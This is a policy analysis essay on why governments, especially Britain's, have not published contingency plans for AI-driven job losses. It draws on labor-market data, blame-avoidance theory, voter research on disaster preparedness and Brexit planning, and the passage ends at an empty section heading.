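# Why governments delay public contingency planning for AI job losses

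## What governments say and do not say about AI and jobs

Labor displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) happens when employers cut jobs or leave them unfilled because AI does the tasks. Economists disagree about how much of it to expect. Several governments now study the severe cases, but they have published very little about how they would respond to one. A contingency plan would fill this gap by stating who will do what, and with which resources, if a specified event occurs.

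In June 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible futures for testing policy and does not claim that any of them will happen. Two of the five include widespread labor displacement by 2030. A line at the front reads "This is not a statement of policy." The office gave no likelihoods, and it deliberately left out any government response so that departments could test their own responses against the scenarios. No department has published a resulting plan with a budget or with triggers, which are measurable conditions, such as an unemployment rate, that start a planned action.

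### Five steps from talk to commitment

Governments can stop at several points between worrying about an event and promising to act on it. A five-step scale distinguishes these points.

| Step | What exists | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Private discussion | Ministers or officials discuss severe job losses in meetings, exercises or confidential advice | Nothing, unless someone leaks the papers or a freedom-of-information request frees them |
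| Published scenario | A public description of a possible future, with no response attached | Argue about the future, and ask what the government would do |
| Announced plan | A minister's word that a plan exists or is on its way, with no text to read | Ask for the text |
| Published plan | A text that names actions and who should take them | Judge the actions, and check later whether anyone took them |
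| Binding commitment | A published promise with a duty in law, a budget or a trigger behind it | Hold the government to it, in court, in parliament or in the press |

The ladder ranks how firmly a government has publicly committed itself to act. It does not rank preparedness, the tested ability to act when the event comes, which can be high even if a plan is secret and low even if it is published. Governments also have some binding commitments that never mention AI. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays people who qualify whether or not AI caused their job loss. So a country without an AI jobs plan still has some protections, but these general programs may not fit the losses. In the United States, for instance, claimants normally need a record of recent earnings, which excludes graduates who have never found work.

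"No public plan" can mean that nobody in government has written a plan, that officials have written one and kept it private, or that a published document commits nobody because it names no responsible minister, funding or date. Outsiders cannot tell the first case from the second without a leak or an official inquiry. Ministers with nothing written may doubt that the losses are coming, or lack the staff to think about them. Ministers who hide a finished plan have already judged the risk serious enough to plan for, so their silence needs another explanation, possibly blame avoidance (choosing actions, words or silence to limit blame, even when that means giving up credit or good policy).

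Most of what the public can see on AI and jobs goes no further than published scenarios. There is more activity in the United States, but no firmer commitment. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Washington policy institute Brookings, describes the year's proposals as "a soup, not a plan". They include more generous unemployment insurance, taxes on companies' use of AI, and public funds that would share out the wealth AI produces. New York City's comptroller has published economic scenarios for AI and the city's finances, and in June the AI developer Anthropic published a policy framework based on its own scenarios, but neither document obliges a government to act.

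Governments have made firmer public commitments in some other fields. German law sets an end date for coal power and funds the regions that will lose coal jobs, and British law requires ministers to publish a program for adapting to climate change. British pandemic planning was much less public. Officials ran a large exercise in 2016 and withheld the report for years.

### The labor market in late 2026

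Headline figures show no jobs crisis in either Britain or the United States. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) reports that US unemployment fell to 4.0% that month even though employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. The rate fell only because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants work has it, but others were alarmed.

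Hiring stalled that month but the unemployment rate fell, which is a problem for anyone designing a trigger based on that rate. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so displaced workers who stop searching drop out of the rate. The November figures do not show that AI caused the departures, but a plan that waited for the headline rate to rise would have missed them whatever the cause.

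British unemployment was 4.6% in July to September (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September*), though the Office for National Statistics warned that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain. Young people are doing worse than average. *Labour Market Briefing* (Vigar, 2026), from the Learning and Work Institute, a British research body, puts the number not in work, education or training at around a million, a level Britain has not exceeded since 2013. Vacancies are falling, and hospitality and retail, where many people start out, lost 140,000 jobs in a year. Most of those are not the office jobs at the center of the AI debate, so AI is unlikely to fully explain the losses.

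The number of layoffs that employers blame on AI is the most quoted figure and probably the weakest. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, in the firm's *Challenger Report*), and attributed 28% of them to AI (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*). That was 20,992 cuts, which brought the total attributed to AI to 142,393 since January and 214,218 since the firm began tracking the reason in 2023, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*).

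The share of announced job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 7% in January and 40% in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May. By October it had dropped to around 3%, if November's count was more than sixteen times October's, as 中财网 reported. Employers also supply the reasons themselves, and a company that hired too many people has reason to blame technology, a practice that critics call "AI washing". The totals are also small compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month.

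Still, the series may reflect a real change. From January to November 2026, employers announced 160% more AI-attributed cuts than in the same months of 2025, while announced cuts of all kinds fell 41%. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, pointed out that the companies citing AI in November included insurers and makers of consumer goods, whereas earlier they had been mainly technology firms. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

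### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records give better evidence, because they do not depend on anyone's explanation of a layoff. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, used records through June 2026 from ADP, which runs payrolls for roughly one in six American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, which is roughly the share of tasks that language models could do or speed up, and then tracked employment by age.

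*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the August revision of the study, reports no widespread displacement across the economy but does report a gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

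The gap exists mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people, and firing adds little to it. It is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist a worker. Pay has hardly changed.

Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, thinks young people are struggling because employers in general are neither hiring nor firing much, not because of AI (Fortune, 2026). Such a market would hurt anyone looking for a first job, but it does not obviously explain why young people in less exposed occupations gained ground over the same years. The Stanford economists also tested several other explanations. The gap remains when they drop technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for exposure to interest rates and remote work.

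Other checks gave less support. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring, the check most relevant to Slok's explanation, point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to the details of the method. The economists call their patterns descriptive and decline to name a cause. AI plausibly explains some of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

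### Why the same figures fit a mild and a severe future

On the mild reading, AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, the rest of the economy is near full employment, and the gap will level off as young people choose other work. On the severe reading, this is how a large displacement would begin. Employers stop hiring before they start firing, because leaving a post unfilled is cheaper and draws less attention than a layoff, and the effect stays too small to move national totals until it spreads to experienced staff.

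Early data cannot show whether AI job losses will be mild or severe. In a made-up example, AI has displaced 0.1% of a country's jobs after one year. The total then grows by 0.1 percentage points a year in the mild case and doubles every year in the severe case. Both totals are 0.2% after two years. After three years they are 0.3% and 0.4%, a difference no larger than the smallest change a published unemployment rate can show. After eight years they are 0.8% and 12.8%.

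Which path is nearer the truth depends on how fast employers change their staffing in response to what AI can do. AI's abilities have grown fast. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, of the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. In March 2024 these were tasks that take a person roughly 4 minutes, and by February 2026 they were tasks that take 12 hours. Employment figures for mid-2026 mostly reflect decisions that managers made about earlier, weaker systems. In January the UK government conceded in its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

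### The dispute over size and speed

Some economists think mass unemployment from AI is unlikely. In *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026), a March briefing, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argues that mass unemployment would require AI to produce huge productivity gains and to mainly replace workers instead of making them more productive. The firm sees plenty of evidence that AI helps people do their jobs better, and notes that earlier technologies destroyed some jobs and created others.

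In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on the abilities themselves. For jobs, that would mean losses slow enough for workers and institutions to adjust. They still urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

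Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, fits neither camp neatly. He is known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, yet he thinks 10% job displacement within the next decade is likely, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief*, a Washington Post newsletter. If he is right, the Oxford Economics test is too strict, because AI could replace many workers without making the economy much richer. That would be a worse outcome for a treasury, which would have more claimants and little extra tax revenue. Spread evenly, though, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, which an economy may absorb far more easily than a 10% loss in two or three years.

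Forecasts also differ in what they count. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a repost from the newsletter Platformer, mentions a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists. Half expected no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. Even with no net change, millions of people could lose work while others find it. Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum projection that 92 million jobs will disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million will appear. A contingency plan has to deal with the people who lose those 92 million jobs, because they may live in the wrong places or have the wrong skills for the new ones.

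### The economists' call to act

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers released a short joint statement. Sixteen of them are Nobel laureates, according to the accompanying press release, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, lead author of the payroll study, organized the statement with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The signers warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and they ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building institutions now. Korinek said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

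Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke signed the warning, and none of them depends on the AI industry's reputation. Other signers have ties to AI companies, which gain when people believe their products are powerful, so a reader might discount their support. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also signed. The wording is also conditional. The opening claim, quoted by Newsday (2026), is that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", which someone who expects modest job losses could sign.

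The signers named no occupations, timeline or legislation. That probably helped to gather so many names, but it leaves governments with nothing specific to accept or refuse. Brookings describes how uncertainty about AI's effects has fed the complaint that it is too early to take much action, or even to discuss scenarios. That is a serious objection to a large permanent program, which would waste a lot of money if the losses never came, but a much weaker one to a contingency plan, which would spend most of its money only if its trigger were met.

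## Why silence can pay: blame avoidance and rival explanations

A contingency plan would cost little until its trigger was met, so it is hard to see why a government that takes the severe scenarios seriously would not publish one. The usual explanation in political science is that ministers weigh the political consequences. A government that publishes a plan gets bad headlines now, and any credit may go to another government years later. Less cynical explanations also fit the silence, and most can be checked against what governments do.

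### Why politicians fear blame more than they want credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions and care less about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. A tax reform that gives £100 each to ten people and takes £100 each from eight leaves the group £200 better off overall. But if a loss is twice as likely as an equal gain to change someone's vote, the eight losers count as much as sixteen winners, and a politician counting votes would leave the tax alone.

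Weaver described eight ways in which politicians respond to this.

| Strategy | What the politician does |
|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps the issue out of debate, so that nobody has to take a position |
| Redefine the issue | Finds a new version of the choice that spreads or hides the losses |
| Throw good money after bad | Spends more on a failing policy to put off admitting the losses |
| Pass the buck | Gets someone else to make the decision |
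| Find a scapegoat | Blames a predecessor or an outsider |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Switches to the popular side once it is clear which side that is |
| Circle the wagons | Acts jointly with rivals, so that nobody stands out |
| "Stop me before I kill again" | Gives up the power to decide, so that nobody can blame the decision |

Limiting the agenda is the blame-avoidance strategy that most closely resembles governments' silence on AI and jobs. A minister who publishes nothing avoids having to answer the questions a plan would raise about which occupations the government expects to shrink, who would get help and who would pay.

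Blame avoidance can also lead politicians to commit to a rule in advance rather than stay silent. When a parliament ties pensions to prices, its members lose the chance to announce a generous increase each year, but they also avoid the yearly anger over a small one. A rule that automatically extends unemployment benefits in a slump has the same appeal. Ministers who think a shock is likely may therefore find a binding rule safer than having to decide in public during the crisis.

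In a later essay, *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver (2013) argued that politics dominated by negative messages about opponents tends to end in stalemate. The same could happen with AI and jobs. An opposition can attack a plan the day it comes out, as proof that ministers have given up on people's jobs, but attacking the lack of a plan can have much effect only after the jobs have gone.

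### Hood's three groups of strategies

Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, sorted such tactics into three groups in the book *The Blame Game* (2011).

Presentational strategies change how the public sees a harm. Officeholders make excuses, change the subject or avoid attention. A minister might talk only about the new opportunities AI brings, or blame a rise in graduate unemployment entirely on interest rates. The notice on Britain's AI scenarios that they are not a statement of policy also lets ministers disown the gloomier ones. But the notice is accurate, so nobody can infer a motive from it.

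Agency strategies concern who is formally responsible. A government could make a skills agency, regional mayors or a task force of employers responsible for handling AI job losses, then blame them if things went badly. Some evidence suggests that politicians behave this way. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who found that elected officials given performance data became more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor results.

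With policy strategies, officeholders choose policies that leave little to blame them for. If they offer everyone a retraining voucher, for example, a worker who does not use it or picks the wrong course appears responsible for the failure. They can also promise nothing beyond ordinary unemployment insurance, so they cannot be accused of breaking a larger promise. Hood counted abstinence, or staying out of an activity altogether, as a policy strategy.

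Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before anything has gone wrong, from reactive blame avoidance, which follows a failure, and model them as consecutive decisions. Silence about a plan is anticipatory, and it leaves every reactive tactic available for later. A government that said nothing in 2026 could still blame technology companies or announce an inquiry in 2029. Anticipatory blame avoidance is also harder to study, because it may leave no trace unless somebody leaks a document, whereas reactive blame avoidance produces speeches and press releases.

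### Problem denial in climate policy

Howlett (2014) applied Hood's account to climate change in *Why are Policy Innovations Rare and so Often Negative*. Howlett describes policymakers in democracies as so averse to risk that they rarely act unless the circumstances and the nature of the problem favor action. When they do act, the new policy may be "negative", meaning it serves to deny the problem or limit blame for it and does little to solve it.

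The harm from climate change and AI job losses builds slowly and has many causes, and the worst of it may arrive after today's ministers have left. In both cases, a government can play down the evidence, offer small programs that look like action, or present the change as something no government could stop. Each of these lowers the blame ministers can expect without requiring a budget.

The comparison with climate policy is weaker on the evidence. By 2014 climate scientists had long agreed that human activity was warming the planet, so a government that denied it was rejecting a settled finding. Economists have no such agreement about AI and jobs. A minister who says the losses may never come could be practicing problem denial, or could find Oxford Economics' analysis convincing.

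### Whether voters reward preparation

Blame-avoidance theory depends on how voters behave, and the best-known evidence comes from American disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined federal spending records, disaster damage estimates and presidential election results for American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, paid out after a disaster, from preparedness spending, such as flood control and firefighter training. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county when either kind of spending rose there, allowing for the county's usual leanings and the national mood in each election.

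Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly below zero. In line with these incentives, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

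This was expensive for the public. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 over the long run. The larger figure depends on assumptions about interest rates and how fast flood defenses wear out. Both figures are averages, and Healy and Malhotra accept that the best project the government hasn't yet funded would probably save less per dollar.

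The researchers also tested why voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Impatience did not seem to explain this, because relief had much the same effect whether the researchers counted three years of spending or only the last one. Bigger preparedness projects also did no better than small ones. The difference seemed to depend on who received the money, as voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for a lost crop, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. If the same holds for jobs, a government would gain more support from sending checks to laid-off workers than from having set up the office that sends them.

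Malhotra later used the finding in Good Authority, a politics site, to explain why the United States was so badly equipped for a pandemic. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Its voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. This can happen because voters don't know politicians' motives. They cannot easily tell whether money spent now against a distant danger is prudence or a favor to the contractors who receive it, so even an honest politician has a reason to hold back. A minister who set up a large retraining fund years before any layoffs would be open to the same suspicion.

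Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the usual conclusion that voters do not care about prevention. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions. So they surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. A majority favored prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Few found the risk of corruption a strong reason to prefer relief, which counts against the suspicion of corruption in Gailmard and Patty's model.

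They also asked people to rate an imaginary governor seeking re-election, who either had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief. They told respondents that any increase came with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. Real votes also suggest support for preparedness. Between 1990 and 2022, American voters approved 82% of the 11 disaster-preparedness measures that state legislatures put to them at general elections, compared with about 75% of all such measures.

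The two sets of findings can both be right. People in the survey knew what the governor had done because the researchers had just told them. Real voters seldom hear about a levee that held, but they are more likely to hear about relief because it follows a disaster that was on the news. Gilens and colleagues think this lack of information and officials' mistaken beliefs about what the public wants explain much of the underspending. They cite a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in which state legislators wrongly assumed their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness. Ministers who misread voters in the same way would stay silent about AI and jobs even if a plan would be popular.

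I would not apply any of this directly to AI, though. Voters don't blame a president for causing an earthquake, but they may well blame a government for job losses, especially if it has spent years encouraging companies to use AI. A published plan is also much more visible than a levee, so the bad news in it would be a bigger problem than a lack of attention.

The political scientist Alan Jacobs is less pessimistic about democracies. His *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States and found that governments do sometimes impose costs now for later benefits. They do so when leaders feel fairly safe at the next election, expect the investment to benefit society, and can get it past the groups that would bear the cost. For AI job losses, the expected benefit is the weak point, because experts disagree about whether the losses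 will come.

Jacobs and Scott Matthews also ran survey experiments on why Americans discount future benefits. In work published in 2012, they traced much of this discounting to doubt that the benefits would arrive, and less of it to impatience. This is an argument for binding commitments, since people may be more willing to pay for a plan if a law or a protected fund makes it hard for the next government to cancel it.

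### A worked example

The invented numbers below illustrate the incentive. The units can be read as points of support in the polls.

Publishing a plan costs a government C now, through alarming headlines and arguments about who would pay. If the job losses come later, a government that had published a plan escapes an amount of blame, R. The saving counts only if the shock happens, which has probability p, and if the same government is still in office, which has probability q. So publishing pays when

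q × p × R > C

Let C = 2, R = 10, q = 0.5 and p = 0.2. The expected saving from publishing is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1, which is less than the cost of 2, so ministers do better by staying silent. The break-even point is p = 0.4, above which ministers do better by publishing. At p = 0.6, for example, the expected saving is 3.

A legal duty to publish changes the result even if the danger stays the same. If every government has to release a plan every few years, the release is routine, and ministers can say that the law requires it. If this cuts C to 0.5, publishing is the better choice even at p = 0.2, since 1 is more than 0.5.

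The example suggests that plans will tend to appear late. If ministers start at p = 0.2 and raise their estimate by 0.1 a year, they do not pass the break-even point until the third year, which leaves less time to build anything. A cabinet that expects to lose the next election would stay silent for longer, because q = 0.25 raises the break-even point to p = 0.8. With q = 0.9 it falls to about 0.22, which fits Jacobs' finding that electoral safety helps. The public has no reason to care about q, because workers lose their jobs whichever party is in power.

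This model leaves out the workers a plan would help and ministers who care about them. It includes no credit from voters, although Gilens and colleagues give some reason to expect it. It also omits two possible effects of publishing a plan. Frightened firms might stop hiring, which would change p, and a failed plan could increase the blame because critics would have a list of promises to check.

The biggest gap in this model is probably that it leaves out planning in secret. Suppose a secret plan would save half of R, and a leak would do ministers 4 units of damage, twice as much as publishing, because they would have to explain the concealment as well as the contents. With p and q as before, the plan is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5. If the chance of a leak is 0.3, the expected damage is 1.2, and it is safest to write nothing. If the chance is 0.1, the expected damage is 0.4, and a secret plan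 is just worth having. So fear of leaks can stop officials from preparing at all, which is worse for the public than preparing in private.

### Six rival explanations

Accusations of blame avoidance are hard to prove because a minister who is avoiding blame will usually give another reason, and that reason is often true. The table lists blame avoidance and six alternative explanations, with evidence that would support or weaken each.

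| Explanation | What governments would do if it were right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame avoidance | Stay silent when free to choose, and publish when a law, a parliament or a leak forces them | Early, voluntary publication by a government that could easily lose office |
| Real uncertainty | Put off expensive programs, but publish cheap conditional plans | Silence even about plans that cost almost nothing |
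| Fear of self-fulfilling announcements | Keep bad scenarios secret as well as plans | Governments that publish the scenario and withhold only the response |
| Protection of candid advice | Withhold drafts and minutes, but release the finished plan | Finished plans that stay secret for years |
| Fiscal exposure | Publish plans without sums of money, entitlements or triggers | Silence about measures that cost nothing |
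| A growth strategy that needs AI | Say least in the ministries that promote AI | Equal silence about risks that no ministry is promoting |
| Lack of capacity or attention | Have no draft in the files | Finished plans that ministers held back |

Economists have long argued that waiting has value when spending is hard to reverse and better information is coming. A government that builds retraining centers for office workers in 2027 may find by 2030 that it put them in the wrong towns, or that nobody needed them. But a government can hold off on spending and still write a contingency plan, which sets out in advance what it will do once the information arrives. Uncertainty could still explain why a plan is vague, because nobody knows which occupations it should name.

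The fear of self-fulfilling announcements comes from banking, where a rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail. Similarly, households told to expect mass layoffs could spend less, firms could hold back on hiring, and students could drop courses that would have led to work. These effects would probably be slower than a bank run, because people cannot withdraw from the labor market overnight. Central banks' published stress tests offer a way to test this fear.

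Officials also need to be able to tell ministers unwelcome things. British freedom-of-information law lets departments withhold material on unfinished policy, and advice whose release would inhibit frank discussion, if the public interest favors secrecy. American law similarly protects internal deliberations. The British government withheld its report on Exercise Cygnus, a pandemic exercise, for years, partly on such grounds. But the need for frank advice only justifies withholding the papers behind a decision, not a finished plan, which has to reach the employers and local offices that would carry it out.

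Finance ministries have their own reason to object to public plans, because a published promise commits the government to spending. Suppose a government promised £15,000 a year to each displaced worker. That would cost £1.5 billion a year if 100,000 people qualified and £15 billion if a million did, and tax revenue would be falling at the same time. Once the promise was public, groups that narrowly missed qualifying would also press to be included. A treasury could reasonably want to keep its options open, and this explanation best accounts for plans that include no funding.

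Several governments are counting on AI for growth, which depends on companies and workers using it. A ministry that urged firms to adopt AI while publishing a plan for the people it displaces would give its critics material, and staff who read the plan might resist the tools. Staying silent for these reasons is close to blame avoidance, but the aim is different because ministers sincerely believe that adoption is good for the country and that talk of job losses would slow it. Such a government might still publish a plan if it decided that workers accept new technology more easily when they know what help they would get.

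Finally, a government may have no plan to publish, because the officials who could write one may be busy with this year's crises and may have no good ideas to put in it. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argues that political support for action on AI job losses is growing but no politically viable policy exists. Leicht judges an idea by whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce it as a bill tomorrow. A universal basic income fails this test because a majority of Americans already opposed it in 2020. Giving everyone a share of computing power fails because hardly anyone wants one. Leicht also expects barriers to AI adoption to leave a country's firms behind their competitors.

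Leicht also gives a reason to doubt that politicians are simply afraid of the subject. Voters usually blame policymakers for widespread job losses, but both American parties could see the issue as one that splits the other side's voters, and an ambitious politician gains by claiming it early. That incentive would produce plenty of speeches and perhaps some announced plans, but few binding commitments.

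### Brexit: no plan, then a leaked one

Before Britain's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, David Cameron's government, which wanted to remain, told departments not to prepare for a vote to leave. Voters chose to leave, and Cameron announced his resignation the next morning. Within weeks the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee called the decision not to plan "gross negligence".

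Uncertainty cannot explain the failure to plan for a Leave vote, because the polls were close and the date was fixed. Fear of frightening people cannot explain it either, because in May 2016 the Treasury published a forecast that a Leave vote would cause a recession and add about 500,000 to unemployment. The forecast helped the ministers' campaign, but they were unwilling to prepare a response to it. A plan might have leaked, which would have made leaving look manageable. This seems to fit the invented example in which the risk of a leak makes it safest to write nothing, although other motives may have played a part, including a sincere belief that Remain would win.

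The Bank of England did prepare. On the morning after the vote, its governor, Mark Carney, said it was ready to provide more than £250 billion to keep the banking system supplied with cash. The Bank has a legal duty to protect financial stability, and its leaders do not stand for election. Its preparation roughly fits the blame-avoidance account, but it would also make sense if the Bank simply had more staff and practice at this kind of work.

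By 2019 the danger was leaving without a deal, and this time officials had done a lot of planning for the disruption that might follow, under the code name Operation Yellowhammer. That August the *Sunday Times* published a leaked Yellowhammer document, which warned of long delays for trucks crossing the Channel and of threats to supplies of medicine and fresh food. Michael Gove, the minister in charge of the preparations, called it a worst case, but the newspaper said its copy had described the same assumptions as a base scenario.

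On September 9 members of parliament voted to make the government publish the Yellowhammer papers and private messages between advisers. Two days later ministers released a few pages labeled as worst-case planning assumptions but refused to hand over the messages. The refusal fits the candid-advice explanation. The late release of the assumptions fits blame avoidance better, since ministers published them only after a leak and after losing the vote.

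In the same months, however, ministers announced £2.1 billion of extra money for leaving without a deal and ran a large advertising campaign telling businesses to get ready. Boris Johnson's government wanted the EU to believe that it would walk away, so visible preparation helped its negotiating position. The list of expected harms did not, and the government held it back.

It is not clear that publishing the Yellowhammer assumptions hurt Johnson's Conservatives, who won a large majority three months later, in December 2019. But Brexit dominated that election, so the result is weak evidence about the political harm of publishing a plan. Britain then left with a deal, so nobody found out whether the Yellowhammer preparations would have worked.

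## Britain: published scenarios and an unpublished plan

Britain is a useful test of these explanations. Its officials have written publicly about severe AI job losses since 2023, and a minister said in September 2026 that he was working on a contingency plan, but the government does not appear to have published any of it.

### The first scenarios, 2023 to 2025

The Government Office for Science, which brings scientific evidence to ministers, wrote its first AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. In its 2026 edition, the office dates their publication to April 2025, which is correct for the full report. But a summary came out on October 25, 2023, in an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

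One of the five futures in that summary was titled "AI disrupts the workforce". In it, firms in fields such as accounting, IT and transport have automated many jobs by 2030, unemployment and poverty are rising, and the public is angry. The officials added questions for policymakers, including how to deal with the unemployment and whether the tax system should respond to the profits from automation. The British magazine Big Issue reported the warning about unemployment and poverty. Officials had raised the problem publicly nearly three years before a minister spoke of a contingency plan.

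The officials promised that the full report would follow shortly. Its cover is dated January 2024, but it went online on April 28, 2025, eighteen months after the summary. Britain changed government in July 2024, so the report went unpublished for about six months under Conservative ministers and nearly ten under Labour ones. The summary had already made the bleakest jobs scenario public, so ministers had little to gain by withholding the rest, though reluctance could still explain the delay. An election year and a small team would also explain it.

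*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the full report from the Government Office for Science, described how the office built the scenarios and what the public thought of them. The office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and who controls it. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The office dropped those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the final five scenarios.

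It also commissioned a small, quick study of public opinion. Participants thought government and regulators were responsible for protecting jobs as well as making AI safe. The finding matters for blame avoidance because officials had some evidence by early 2024 about whom voters would blame for AI job losses.

### January 2026: a speech and a new unit

On January 28, 2026, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, gave her first speech on AI in that job. In *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) said that Britain was in a race the government meant to win, and that the government's mission was to help people through the changes that AI "inevitably brings". Calling the changes inevitable is one way to reduce blame for them, since people can't expect a minister to prevent them. But in the same sentence Kendall promised help, and voters can hold the government to that promise.

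That day the government also published *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio, 2026), which contains jobs projections produced at the University of Warwick with DSIT's support. The researchers had finished by March 2025, so this report also went unpublished for about ten months. Like the scenarios, it came with a notice that it did not represent government policy.

Also in January, ministers announced a cross-government AI and future of work unit to study AI's effect on jobs. It published very little in its first months. By July, Justin Madders, a Labour member of parliament and former employment minister, was complaining that he had seen almost nothing from it beyond the press release announcing it.

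### The June 2026 scenarios

The first edition treated jobs as one part of a broader uncertainty about how much people would use AI. Reviewers objected, and for the June 2026 edition the Government Office for Science made labor displacement its own uncertainty. Scoring it separately lets the office describe a future in which nearly every firm uses AI but few people lose their jobs, or one in which weaker systems still cause large layoffs.

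The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. The table gives the three scores that matter most for jobs.

| Scenario | AI capability | Adoption | Labor displacement | Jobs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses or hiring cuts mostly in junior, routine roles, and displaced workers often take large pay cuts |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers, most of whom find worse-paid work |
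| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Unemployment stable, many new roles, and pay growing as fast as in the 2000s |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment at "recession-era levels", and half of those replaced find no new job |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment above recession levels, and again half of those replaced find no new job |

In both severe scenarios, large and sudden job losses begin in 2029. Most firms automate work that people can do remotely, and entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors. In one, Transformation Economy, the profits go mostly to American companies, and unemployed people spend less, which cancels out almost all the growth that AI would otherwise bring. The government collects less income tax just as it has to pay more in benefits. In the other, Take-Off, the economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War, but the gains go mainly to people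 who own assets.

The scores are assumptions, not findings, but they show why a plan could not rely on measures of AI's abilities alone. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, but in Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and firms mostly use AI to produce more with the staff they have. Open Frontier has much weaker AI than Augmented Growth but more displacement, because its firms use AI to replace people. A trigger based on what AI can do would therefore go off too early in Augmented Growth and too late in Open Frontier.

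### What the scenarios leave out

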